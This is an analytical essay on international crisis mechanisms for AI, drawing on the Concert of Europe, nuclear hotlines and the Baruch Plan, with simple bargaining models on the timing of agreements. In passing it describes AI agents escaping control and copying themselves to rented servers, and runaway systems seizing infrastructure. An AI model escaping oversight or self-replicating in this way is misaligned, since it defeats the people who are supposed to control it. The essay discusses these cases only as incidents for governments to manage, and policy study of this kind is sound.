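Belgium can't settle this dispute, because nearly every theory fits it. Louis-Philippe may have given up the crown out of restraint, because he had promised to in front of the other powers, or because he feared the British navy. Russia's conduct towards the Ottomans is a better test. When the Greeks revolted in 1821, Tsar Alexander I had a popular cause, a large army and a weak opponent, but he did not attack after Austria and Britain appealed to him to preserve the alliance. Kagan's account doesn't easily explain that restraint. Schroeder's has trouble with 1828, when Alexander's successor,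 Nicholas, did attack. Even so, Nicholas took little European territory after winning, because his advisers preferred a weak neighbour to one that collapsed and left the powers competing for its land.

The two cases suggest that the Concert was most useful to powers that already preferred a compromise and needed help finding one. In 1914 Germany and Austria-Hungary did not want a compromise, and the Concert had no way to change that.

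### What would carry over to AI?

The ambassadors' conferences are a better model for AI than the grand congresses because their members were in place before the crisis and dealt with one problem at a time. A council could keep officials from each member state in one city, each with a direct line to their government and an engineer to call. If an AI agent escaped, they would meet about that agent and leave other disputes, such as chip exports, to other negotiators.

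The rule that no power may change the settlement on its own is harder to apply to AI. The 1815 settlement set borders, and everyone could tell when an army had crossed one. AI has no such baseline, because capabilities change every few months, mostly inside private companies. A rule against improving them unilaterally would limit development rather than manage crises.

The rule could apply to what governments do in response to an AI incident. Members might promise to meet before sabotaging or bombing an AI project, or disabling a system in a third country. A missile strike on a data centre would be as visible as an army crossing a border, but members could break the promise through covert sabotage without much fear of discovery. Washington and Moscow accepted a similar duty of urgent consultation in 1973, and it doesn't seem to have changed what either did the first time it was tested.

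The prospects for an AI council depend partly on which account of the Concert is right. If Schroeder and Jervis are right, they are poor, because today's leaders share no memory of an AI disaster comparable to the Napoleonic Wars. Slantchev's account is more encouraging, because it requires only that every member lose if the council breaks down. Washington and Beijing both lose when criminals steal a model that can break into banks. On Mitzen's account, members should make their promises in public. That is easy for a general pledge to consult but awkward during an incident, when a company and its government want to keep the details quiet.

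### Designs for a wider table

In 2021 Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a global concert in *The New Concert of Powers*. Its six members would be China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States. Each would send a senior permanent representative to a headquarters with a small secretariat, and leaders would meet there regularly and at short notice in a crisis. Members would consult one another but leave binding decisions to the United Nations and other bodies. Haass and Kupchan think this would let members speak more frankly than in the UN Security Council, where vetoes often block action.

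Haass and Kupchan's plan covers security and technology in general, so AI crises would be only part of the concert's business. This would help if an AI agent escaped, because the representatives would already know each other from other disputes. But the same representatives would also be arguing over Ukraine or Taiwan. Haass and Kupchan wanted the members to oppose changing borders by force, and within a year of their article Russia had launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

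In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a geotechnology stability board, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, to keep an AI crisis in one country from spreading to others. The Financial Stability Board, founded in 2009, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen jurisdictions, including China and the United States. Its members agree on standards, review each other's compliance and publish the results, but the board cannot give orders.

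Crisis management groups, a less famous part of the financial system, may be more useful for AI. For each of the world's most important banks, regulators from its home country and the main countries where it operates form a group that plans for the bank's failure. When Credit Suisse was collapsing in March 2023, Swiss officials could consult American and British colleagues who already knew the bank, although the Swiss government in the end arranged a takeover by UBS instead of carrying out the group's plan. A similar group for each leading AI developer could work out who would call whom if a model escaped, and who had the legal power to shut down a copy. But most governments know little about a model that a lab uses only internally, whereas a bank's regulators see its accounts every month.

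Scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety wanted countries to prepare for AI emergencies together. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the statement. It proposed emergency preparedness agreements, under which national safety authorities would register advanced models and an international body would bring those authorities together. Governments would also agree on tripwires, which are warning signs that call for action, such as a model's ability to self-replicate. Tripwires would help in a crisis because officials could argue about them beforehand. The statement gives little detail about who would meet, and how fast, once a model had set one off.

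The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It mainly aims to halt dangerous AI development, but it also provides ways to handle the disputes a halt would produce. All the parties would form a coalition, which would serve as "a forum for consultation and cooperation". An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as its first members, would set policy, approve inspections at short notice and oversee a technical body. The parties would also commit to a process for resolving disputes, so that they would resort less often to what the draft calls protective actions.

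The council would take new decisions by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. This arrangement is much better suited to judging an incident in a third country than to settling a dispute between the two members. If Washington suspected a secret training run near Chengdu and approving an inspection counted as a new decision, Beijing could block the inspection by withholding its agreement. The Concert had the same weakness, but it had five members, so a power that refused had to do so in front of three others with no direct part in the dispute.

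### China's new organisation

China has meanwhile created the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. In November a foreign ministry spokesman put the number of founding members at 38, according to Yicai's report of a ministry briefing (2026). Neither the United States nor any other large Western country is known to have signed.

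The organisation, WAICO for short, does not yet seem to exist in law. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, according to an analysis by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026), and the ministry said that China was the first country to do so. As of early December, there was no public report that the agreement had entered into force.

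WAICO is not designed as a crisis council. The agreement confines it to civilian AI, so a stray naval drone would be outside its remit. Magliveras lists its functions as building members' AI skills, aligning standards, sharing research and promoting global governance. None of these involves warning or consulting about an incident. Its council will hold one plenary session a year. If it can't reach consensus, it will decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. If all 38 countries joined and only 26 attended a session, 18 votes could pass a decision.

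The council may set up subsidiary bodies, so members could add an emergency unit later. That might help a country such as Laos, which has few AI specialists and would otherwise learn of an incident from the news. The unit would do little in a crisis between the great powers as long as one of them stayed outside WAICO. Iran is among the signatories, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), so Washington would also hesitate to send WAICO details of a software flaw.

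### Two members or more?

Chinese specialists disagree about who should take part, as *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* shows. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that has long advised the government, holds that only China and the United States have the capacity and convening power to lead. Sun Chenghao would extend the pledge on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against a closed club of a few technological powers.

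Two governments can move faster, keep secrets more easily and block each other less often. Say that each member of a council has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any proposed response, and that one objection is enough to stop it. The chance that n members agree is then

$$0.9^n$$

which is 81 per cent for two members and 53 per cent for six. But a larger group can do more once it has agreed. If two governments could contain 60 per cent of incidents by themselves and six could contain 90 per cent, the chance of agreeing on a response that works would be 0.81 × 0.60, or about 49 per cent, for two, and 0.53 × 0.90, or about 48 per cent, for six. With these invented figures the choice makes almost no difference. It would matter more if members' objections tended to come together, as allies' objections often do, or if a few countries controlled most of the machines.

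This drawback of size applies to consultation about what to do next, but hardly to notification, because a warning needs nobody's agreement. A sensible arrangement might therefore be to warn many governments but consult few, bringing in others when an incident concerns them. The two-government designs described earlier would fit within this arrangement with little change.

Russia's claim to a seat rests on its nuclear weapons, since it is not a leader in frontier models. An AI system that misread radar data in Moscow could endanger everyone, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not reach the Russian officers who had to interpret the alarm. Leaving Russia out would also give it a reason to undermine whatever the others agreed. But its war in Ukraine would intrude on the council's discussions, and a government that runs influence campaigns and cyberattacks abroad may be a poor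 partner for discussing hacking tools.

Something like a council that includes Russia has already met. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held a summit in Shenzhen, the first time the three had met together, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date for it. China's foreign minister said officials would keep coordinating. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. It is also vaguer than the treaty of 1815, which at least committed the allies to meeting again at set intervals.

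The summit also showed a limit on three-way talks. China has always refused to negotiate nuclear reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and the declaration did not mention a treaty on reductions. China might more readily accept an exchange about false alarms and AI in early-warning systems, which would not require it to count its warheads. India and Pakistan would also have good reason to join, since a missile fired by one could reach the other in minutes. Talks on these nuclear issues would not need the same members as a council on escaped software agents.

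Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could give a third party's technical opinion in a dispute, though Beijing might discount the opinion of an American ally. Britain played a similar role in 1831, when it mediated between France and the eastern powers. The European Union may learn of an incident early because developers have to report serious ones to its AI Office. But Beijing might also see Britain and the European Union as two more votes for Washington, and Germany stayed away from the conference proposed in 1914 partly because it expected to be outnumbered. Requiring consensus would prevent any member from being outvoted, though it would still be uncomfortable to be the only one objecting.

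States that host data centres should be consulted because they can switch machines off. In the earlier Hangzhou example, the escaped agent left a copy on a rented server in Singapore, and Singapore's police had more power over that copy than Washington or Beijing did. But nobody can list the relevant hosts in advance, because an agent may rent machines in Malaysia one day and in the Gulf the next. Giving every possible host a permanent seat would make the council as large as WAICO. A standing list of duty officers in perhaps thirty countries, any of whom could join a consultation within an hour, would cost much less and probably be enough.

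The role of the companies that build the models is the hardest to settle. Their engineers will usually know more than any official present, and Bremmer and Suleyman's proposed board would deal directly with the largest firms, as financial regulators do with the largest banks. But a developer whose agent had just broken into a hospital's computers would have an interest in calling the event minor, and its competitors would want to learn how its safeguards had failed. Firms could be required to send an engineer who answers questions during the consultation and leaves before governments decide. A company could still persuade its own government in private, whatever the rules on attendance.

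### Deciding for everyone else

The Concert's powers made decisions for smaller states. Belgium was never a member of the London conference on its future, and in 1839 it had to give up parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that it wanted to keep. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London, quoted by The Korea Times, made the same complaint about the Shenzhen summit: "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) reports that the three powers' statement also treated their permanent seats on the UN Security Council as central to reforming the United Nations.

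An AI council could make decisions that were just as hard on outsiders. Its members might agree to disable a data centre in Malaysia because a runaway system was using it, and hospitals there might depend on the same machines. They might also define incidents to suit themselves, counting only those caused by other countries' systems. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, instead propose a framework centred on the United Nations, partly to ensure that countries with little AI of their own have a say.

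Defenders of a concert answer that without one, the great powers will usually handle a crisis by themselves or fail to handle it, rather than put it to a fair vote of all nations, and that small countries suffer most when the powers fail. For the Belgians in 1830, the likely alternatives to the conference were reconquest, partition or a war on their land, and the conference left them with a country of their own. Haass and Kupchan also try to soften the objection. Their concert would only consult, and the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Organization of American States would keep delegations at its headquarters and attend when a matter concerned them.

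This reply is persuasive about speed, since almost two hundred governments cannot decide anything in an afternoon, but it is less persuasive about protection. Prussia was one of the powers that settled Belgium's borders and guaranteed its neutrality. In August 1914 German troops invaded Belgium on their way to France, and the German chancellor dismissed the guarantee as a scrap of paper.

A narrower rule would meet part of the objection. Council members could agree on limits to their own conduct, for instance that none of them would hack a server in a third country and that they would need the host's consent for anything they did on its territory. In the Singapore case this would cause little delay, because the local authorities could probably have the server unplugged before Washington and Beijing had agreed on who should attack it. The rule would be harder to keep if the host refused to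 act or if its government was running the system itself.

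## Why might such mechanisms be easier to build before capabilities and rivalries harden?

People who propose AI crisis mechanisms usually advise building them soon. Godek and Elmgren want Washington and Beijing to develop channels before a crisis makes them necessary, and Elmgren and Koh would rather set one up now than improvise during an emergency. This advice combines several independent claims. Governments may agree more readily while none of them knows who will lead in AI. A government that pulls ahead may break promises it made as an equal. There may be more secrets and business interests to protect later. Officials may also need years of practice before they trust a channel, and AI may be advancing too fast to allow that.

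### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Young, in *The politics of international regime formation* (1989), looked at how governments bargain to explain why they agree on rules for some shared problems but not for others that look much the same. As Levy, Young and Zürn (1995) describe this bargaining in *The Study of International Regimes*, governments seldom know every possible deal or what each side would gain from it, so they search for terms that all of them can accept.

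This ignorance can make such mechanisms easier to build. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) takes the term "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan to describe a party's difficulty in predicting how an arrangement will affect its interests over time. The better-known veil of ignorance, from the philosopher John Rawls, is a thought experiment in which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Governments behind a veil of uncertainty know who they are, but not which side of a rule they will end up on.

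Suppose the United States and China are discussing a rule that the owner of an escaped AI agent must give the other government the agent's activity logs. If each thinks it is as likely to ask for logs as to hand them over, both will want a rule they could accept in either role. Once American labs clearly have the most capable agents, Washington will expect to hand over logs more often than it asks for them, and will prefer a weaker rule. Brennan and Buchanan add that it is harder to tell who will gain from a rule when the rule is more general and lasts longer. For example, it is harder to tell for a rule about any AI system over the next twenty years than for one about stolen language models in 2027.

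The argument that such mechanisms are easier to build early is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than its popularity suggests. Levy and colleagues report that research has given little support to the older theory that a dominant state must supply the rules. They consider it worth examining whether rough equality between the parties leads to agreement, but they do not treat this as established.

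Countries may remain uncertain about which of them will need a crisis mechanism even after the AI race is over. Even if everyone knew that American models were the best, nobody would know which country criminals would attack with the next stolen model. A leading country has more secrets to protect, but it also has more accidents to explain to other countries, so it would have a use for the mechanism too.

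### Promises made as equals

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Part of the answer is that some bargains depend on promises about the future. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but nothing will hold it to that promise later. Its weakening rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traces it to large, rapid shifts in power. If the weakening state is about to lose more than its rival could hand over today, no offer will satisfy it.

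AI could produce a shift like that if one country's labs pulled far ahead within a year or two. Advocates of early action sometimes cite this as a reason to sign while the two sides are still roughly equal. The theory supports them only in part, because a country that later takes the lead has a strong incentive to break a promise it made at parity. If the United States agreed in 2026 to answer China's questions about escaped agents, and by 2029 an honest answer would reveal how its best models worked, it could stop answering. Signing early helps only if something else makes it damaging to leave the agreement, for instance if both governments have built their emergency plans around the channel.

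A crisis channel is less vulnerable to this problem than most agreements because neither side gives up anything lasting in exchange for the other's promise. If the United States stopped sending notices in 2029, China would lose that information but keep its labs and weapons. A country that had dismantled data centres in return for a promise would be much worse off if that promise were broken. The two governments would also have the most to talk about while power was shifting, since a false report about a rival's progress would be especially dangerous then.

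### What governments could not undo

The most detailed recent case for acting early is about restraining AI rather than managing crises. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still halt or slow AI development if they later decided they had to. Barnett considers a scheme in which states ban training runs above a certain size and gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could defeat it and grades each by how hard it would be to reverse.

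Five of the fifteen would be almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in algorithms. Various estimates suggest it cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a cap on the size of training runs would have to keep falling to stay useful. Another is the training of a catastrophically dangerous model. A developer may need 10,000 chips or more to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and the developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy.

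These developments would do much less damage to a crisis mechanism. Two governments can open a crisis line after dangerous models have spread, and they would have more to discuss on it. The main obstacles to a line are political, and Barnett rates three of the five political ones as reversible: AI companies' influence, states' refusal to accept verification, and weak deterrence. The most serious exception is a war between the United States and China, which would rule out even basic diplomacy. Barnett also expects agreement to become harder if more countries develop advanced AI or if fewer of them align with either power.

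Barnett also argues that nobody can see the points of no return in advance, so governments that wait for a clear signal may get it too late. Even a developer can miss its own warning signs. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed with the company that they posed a low catastrophic risk. Diplomats likewise can't know which summit will be the last at which the other side is willing to agree.

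That is a good reason to act early when doing so is easy. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) had already applied it to restraint, arguing that countries should build the means to halt AI before they have the political will to use them. A crisis channel is an easier case, since a government can build one without deciding whether AI development should stop.

### Secrets, companies and habits

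A leading lab now has a lot of information to keep secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers. A company that keeps such evidence from its American competitors is unlikely to want the State Department to discuss it with Beijing.

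This does not show that secrecy is growing, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR called its access to the company's internal data unprecedented. Outsiders have therefore seen more than before, even though the public has not. But Mowshowitz also notes that the acceleration is hard to see in released models and becomes clear only when internal ones are included, so a foreign government that judged by public releases could underestimate its rival. This may keep the veil of uncertainty in place for longer, because a government that has not seen the other side's best model can't be sure that it is behind, though it may also start to fear the worst.

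Company influence matters more for some mechanisms than for others. Barnett expects AI companies to gain political power and use it against restraint, partly because the people who run them believe in the technology and stand to profit from it. But these companies have little reason to oppose a warning line, which might save them from blame for a foreign intelligence operation. They would probably resist a rule that let Chinese officials read their agents' logs, and a richer industry could resist more effectively.

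One reason to build these mechanisms early is that officials need time to make a habit of using them. Levy and colleagues observe that governments have often taken two decades or more to agree on the terms of an international regime, meaning a set of shared rules and practices for one area of their relations. Officials then have to turn the agreed text into a weekly routine. Engineers can install a hotline in a few weeks, but nobody has measured how long it takes duty officers to believe the messages they receive on it.

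Some evidence suggests that building mechanisms early helps when relations later deteriorate. East-West relations worsened sharply between 1979 and 1984, but most existing arrangements survived, including the naval agreement and those on Baltic pollution and trade between the two German states. Areas without settled rules, such as the treatment of foreign journalists, clearly suffered. Perhaps the two sides had agreed first on the subjects that divided them least, which would have gone better anyway. Berlin partly answers that objection, because East and West had quarrelled over the city for almost thirty years and their rules for managing it still held.

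### Less time than before

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's evaluators, who worked at the company for eleven weeks, would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. They guess that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Their estimate from benchmarks is 1.9 times the earlier rate for Anthropic, and 1.4 times when they include models from all developers. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined.

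Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to its research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecast that if nobody deliberately slows development, AI will become good enough at AI research in 2027 that a company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team working without AI.

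If two governments need three years of practice to make a channel reliable, and progress continues at twice the old rate, models will improve in that time by as much as they used to in six years, so the officials would be practising for accidents involving systems they had never seen.

Fast progress also weakens the usual case for waiting until something goes wrong. With a slow technology, governments can respond to a first serious accident by building a mechanism before the next one. With a fast one, an accident they can't handle may come only months after the first one that frightens them. This seems to me the strongest reason to hurry, but fast progress also works against the veil of uncertainty. A government whose labs are using AI to speed up their own research may conclude that it will win, and become less interested in a fair rule.

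### The case for waiting

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course early on, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it and change is expensive. Officials designing an AI channel in 2023 might have written a form that covered faulty drones and chatbots that give dangerous advice, but it probably would not have covered copies of a software agent running on rented servers, which turned out to matter in 2026.

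Collingridge's problem is less severe for a mechanism that officials can easily correct. Levy and colleagues describe agreements on the ozone layer, the Mediterranean and the Baltic that were grossly inadequate at first, but that the parties strengthened as they learned more. Agreements without a good procedure for revision may break down when circumstances change. Elmgren and Koh want their channel to allow for a wider scope and more participants later. This is sensible, because the two sides can easily fix an omission if they have already agreed on who may make changes.

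The second objection is that people won't make sacrifices to prevent a danger they don't believe in. Barnett concedes that world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive verification today, but thinks they may be readier to if they come to think it necessary to avoid catastrophe. In that case, waiting would make agreement easier. The objection has been weaker since Mythos and the escapes of 2026, at least for cyberattacks. It is still strong for a runaway system taking over part of a country's infrastructure, a danger most officials have only read about.

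A state that expects to lead may also refuse to accept limits, and two rivals can both expect to lead. But a leader that doubts it will stay ahead has a reason to accept rules while it can still shape them. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) argues that the winners of major wars have sometimes limited their own power for this reason, to secure an order that would outlast their lead. American policy in 2026 has elements of both attitudes, since the administration has agreed to a channel while resisting limits that might cause it to lose the lead.

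The least obvious objection, again from Fearon, is that states hold out longer for the terms they prefer when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) accepts the common view that a long future helps states cooperate, because a state that cheats has more future cooperation to lose, but adds that it also makes the terms more important. Suppose China would gain 3 a year from its own definition of an incident and 2 a year from the American one. If an agreement signed now would last three years, a year's delay to win the better definition gains China nothing, because two years at 3 equal three years at 2. If it would last ten years, the same delay brings 27 instead of 20.

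This is in tension with Brennan and Buchanan's argument that a long-lasting rule is easier to accept because nobody can foresee its effects. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the clause. Negotiators can easily see who gains from a rule about which ministry runs the line, and may fight over it for years, but they will find it harder to say who gains from a rule about shutting down rogue agents in third countries. The renewal provisions that Elmgren and Koh suggest would lower the stakes of each negotiation, but would also give a government that had pulled ahead a regular opportunity to demand better terms.

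### A worked example

A small invented example puts several of these claims together. Each of two governments gains b from a channel, because warnings prevent some crises, and pays c to set it up and run it. Whichever government becomes the leader in AI also loses d, because its notices disclose more. A government that puts its own chance of leading at p expects to gain

$$b - c - p\,d$$

Let c be 1 and d be 5 throughout. The table shows what happens as fear of AI, which determines b, rises or falls.

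| Situation | b | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader unknown, even odds | 4 | 0.5 for each | Both sign |
| Leader known | 4 | −2 for the leader | The leader refuses |
| Leader unknown, weak fears | 2 | −1.5 for each | Nobody signs |
| Leader known, after a scare | 7 | 1 for the leader | Both sign |

Two moderately worried governments will agree to set up a crisis channel before the AI race is decided. Once it is decided, the leader will refuse, even though the other government would benefit from the channel. But starting early doesn't help if neither government is worried enough, and a bad enough scare can persuade even a government that knows it is ahead to join.

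If each side has an even chance of leading, both will sign early when b is above 3.5. Once the leader is known, it will sign only if b is above 6. At even odds, the date therefore matters only when b is between 3.5 and 6. At b = 4, a government will refuse to sign early if it thinks its chance of leading is above 60 per cent. If each side put its own chance at 70 per cent, each would expect to lose 0.5 by signing, so neither would sign, even though they could not both be right.

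The model leaves out the possibility of quitting, which is another form of the commitment problem. Suppose the two governments sign early and c is mostly the cost of setting up the channel. By the time one emerges as the leader, it has already spent that money, so it compares only b with d. Staying would bring it a gain of 4 and a loss of 5, so it would leave unless the disruption or damage to its reputation from leaving came to more than 1. If d were 3.5 instead, a known leader would refuse to join a new channel, at a net loss of 0.5, but would stay in one it had already paid for, at a net gain of 0.5. This is one way to understand Levy and colleagues' observation that regimes may be easier to maintain than to build.

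The table also leaves out payments between the governments. In the second row, the government that is behind could offer the leading government something worth between 2 and 3, and both would be better off. In principle, such a payment would make the date of signing irrelevant, but the leading government could take it and then stop sending notices, and Congress or the Politburo might block the payment.

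The example also assumes that a scare only makes governments want a channel more. A real scare could leave them too angry to talk, or convince the leader that its secrets were more valuable than it had thought, which would raise d along with b. Shocks can also end agreements. Young mentions a common belief that the United States refused to extend a treaty on northern fur seals in the 1980s because seal numbers had fallen sharply and many animal rights campaigners thought the treaty inadequate.

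### Which duties need an early start?

The leader would lose little from a channel that carried only short warnings, so d might be 1, with c still at 1. Both governments would then sign early if b were more than 1.5, and a known leader would sign late if b were more than 2. The date would decide the outcome only in the narrow range between those values. The bargaining argument for acting early is therefore weak for a simple warning line. The better reasons to hurry are that officials need practice and that an accident could happen next month.

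The argument is much stronger for duties that demand a lot from the leading country, such as handing over an escaped agent's logs, letting foreign specialists examine the agent, and giving advance notice of large training runs. Barnett's suggestion that the United States and China exchange updates on the capabilities of their internal models also falls into this group. The updates would help each government judge an alarming report about the other, but a country with a big lead would have to describe that lead to its main rival. Levy and colleagues expect requirements to be the most hotly contested rules and permissions to be the easiest to put into practice. On that view, a duty to hand over logs would be more contested than Elmgren and Koh's voluntary channel, which is close to a permission.

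Governments should open a warning line as soon as they can, but they could probably still agree on one in 2028. They may not be able to agree on logs or internal capabilities by then. If they follow the usual advice to begin with the easy part, and put off those subjects until the warning line has been shown to work, one side may no longer be interested. Officials could discuss the harder duties in parallel, without delaying the line.

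### Is 2026 still early?

It is fairly late to build such mechanisms before it becomes clear who will lead, but a little uncertainty remains. American labs have the strongest models, and METR's findings suggest that at least one of those labs is speeding up. However, according to Bot Mutiny, METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement. Washington can't be certain that its lead will last, and Beijing has reasons to think it can catch up.

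In another respect, 2026 may be a better time than 2023 was, because both governments have been alarmed and now have real cases from which to write a definition. The best time to negotiate would be after governments know enough about a technology to believe it is dangerous, but before one of them has clearly taken the lead. Autumn 2026 fits that description reasonably well for cyber incidents, although nobody will be able to confirm this until later.

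How long this opportunity lasts depends mostly on the pace of AI research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the two governments have perhaps a year to agree on the more demanding duties before one of them has good reason to believe it has won. If progress slows, they will have more time and know more about what to put in the agreement.

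## Have such mechanisms been built early, or only after a scare?

Most crisis mechanisms arrived long after the danger they address, and many followed a scare. Two treaties, on Antarctica and outer space, came early in that they kept weapons out of places where nobody had yet put them. The boldest early attempt, a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control, failed within about six months.

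### Twelve agreements

In the table, a scare is the most recent alarming event that an agreement could plausibly have answered.

| Agreement | Years since the technology or danger appeared | Time since the last scare | State of the rivalry at signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | 51 (first territorial claim) | Nearly 8 years (Argentine shots over a British party) | Brief thaw after Khrushchev's visit to America |
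| Washington-Moscow hotline, 1963 | 18 (atomic bomb) | 8 months (Cuban missile crisis) | Thaw |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | 9 (Sputnik) | 4½ years (American nuclear test in space) | Fairly calm, despite Vietnam |
| Nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | 26 (atomic bomb) | Nearly 4 years (American bomber crash in Greenland) | Improving, with arms talks under way |
| Naval agreement, 1972 | About 10 (close shadowing at sea) | 4 years (Soviet bomber crash near an American carrier) | Improving |
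| Nuclear-accident convention, 1986 | 32 (nuclear power station) | 5 months (Chernobyl) | Tense but improving |
| Notification centres, 1987 | 42 (atomic bomb) | Nearly 4 years (Able Archer) | Improving fast |
| US-China presidents' line, 1998 | 33 (Chinese bomb) | 2 years (Taiwan Strait) | Improving, between two state visits |
| India-Pakistan nuclear hotline, 2004 | 6 (both countries' tests) | 20 months (border standoff) | Improving, with peace talks resumed |
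| Health regulations, 2005 | Centuries | 22 months (SARS) | No single rivalry |
| US-China defence link, 2008 | 43 (Chinese bomb) | 13 months (Chinese anti-satellite test) | Calmer after a tense year |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | About 4 (ChatGPT) | 2 months (OpenAI agents at Hugging Face) | Trade truce, with chips still in dispute |

Six of the twelve mechanisms came within two years of a scare, and three of those within a year. The dates in the second column depend on what counts as the danger. The hotline came 18 years after the atomic bomb but only six years after the first intercontinental missile, which made slow telegrams so dangerous.

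The last column varies less than the other two. Governments signed nearly all of these agreements when relations were calm or improving, and none at the height of a confrontation. A scare may have made them want a mechanism, but they still needed good enough relations to negotiate one.

### The Baruch Plan

In the summer of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state seriously considered giving up a weapon that no other state had.

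In 1944, a year before the first test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on international control. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's senior science officials, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Roosevelt did not approach Moscow, and the two countries did not negotiate before the United States had a bomb.

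In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, finished a detailed plan. Its expert consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone could not work. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

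Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June, made changes that mattered to the Soviets. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would therefore have learned Soviet secrets before giving up any bombs, and could have stopped partway without losing much.

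A few days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal that reversed the order. All states would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

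Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two governments' interests conflicted around the world, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. They add that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. But the order of the steps would have been a serious obstacle even between friendlier governments, because each plan required the other side to make its hardest concession first, with no guarantee that the rest would follow.

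Acting early did not help the Baruch Plan, because by 1946 everyone knew which country was ahead. Bohr's earlier date was better in this respect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on AI tend to draw cautionary lessons from the plan's failure. Those lessons apply to proposals for international control of AI, but much less to a warning line, which neither government proposed in 1946 and which would not have required anyone to disarm.

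### Antarctica and outer space

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In February 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims but reserved the right to make them later, and other governments feared that one of the two might build military bases or test nuclear weapons there.

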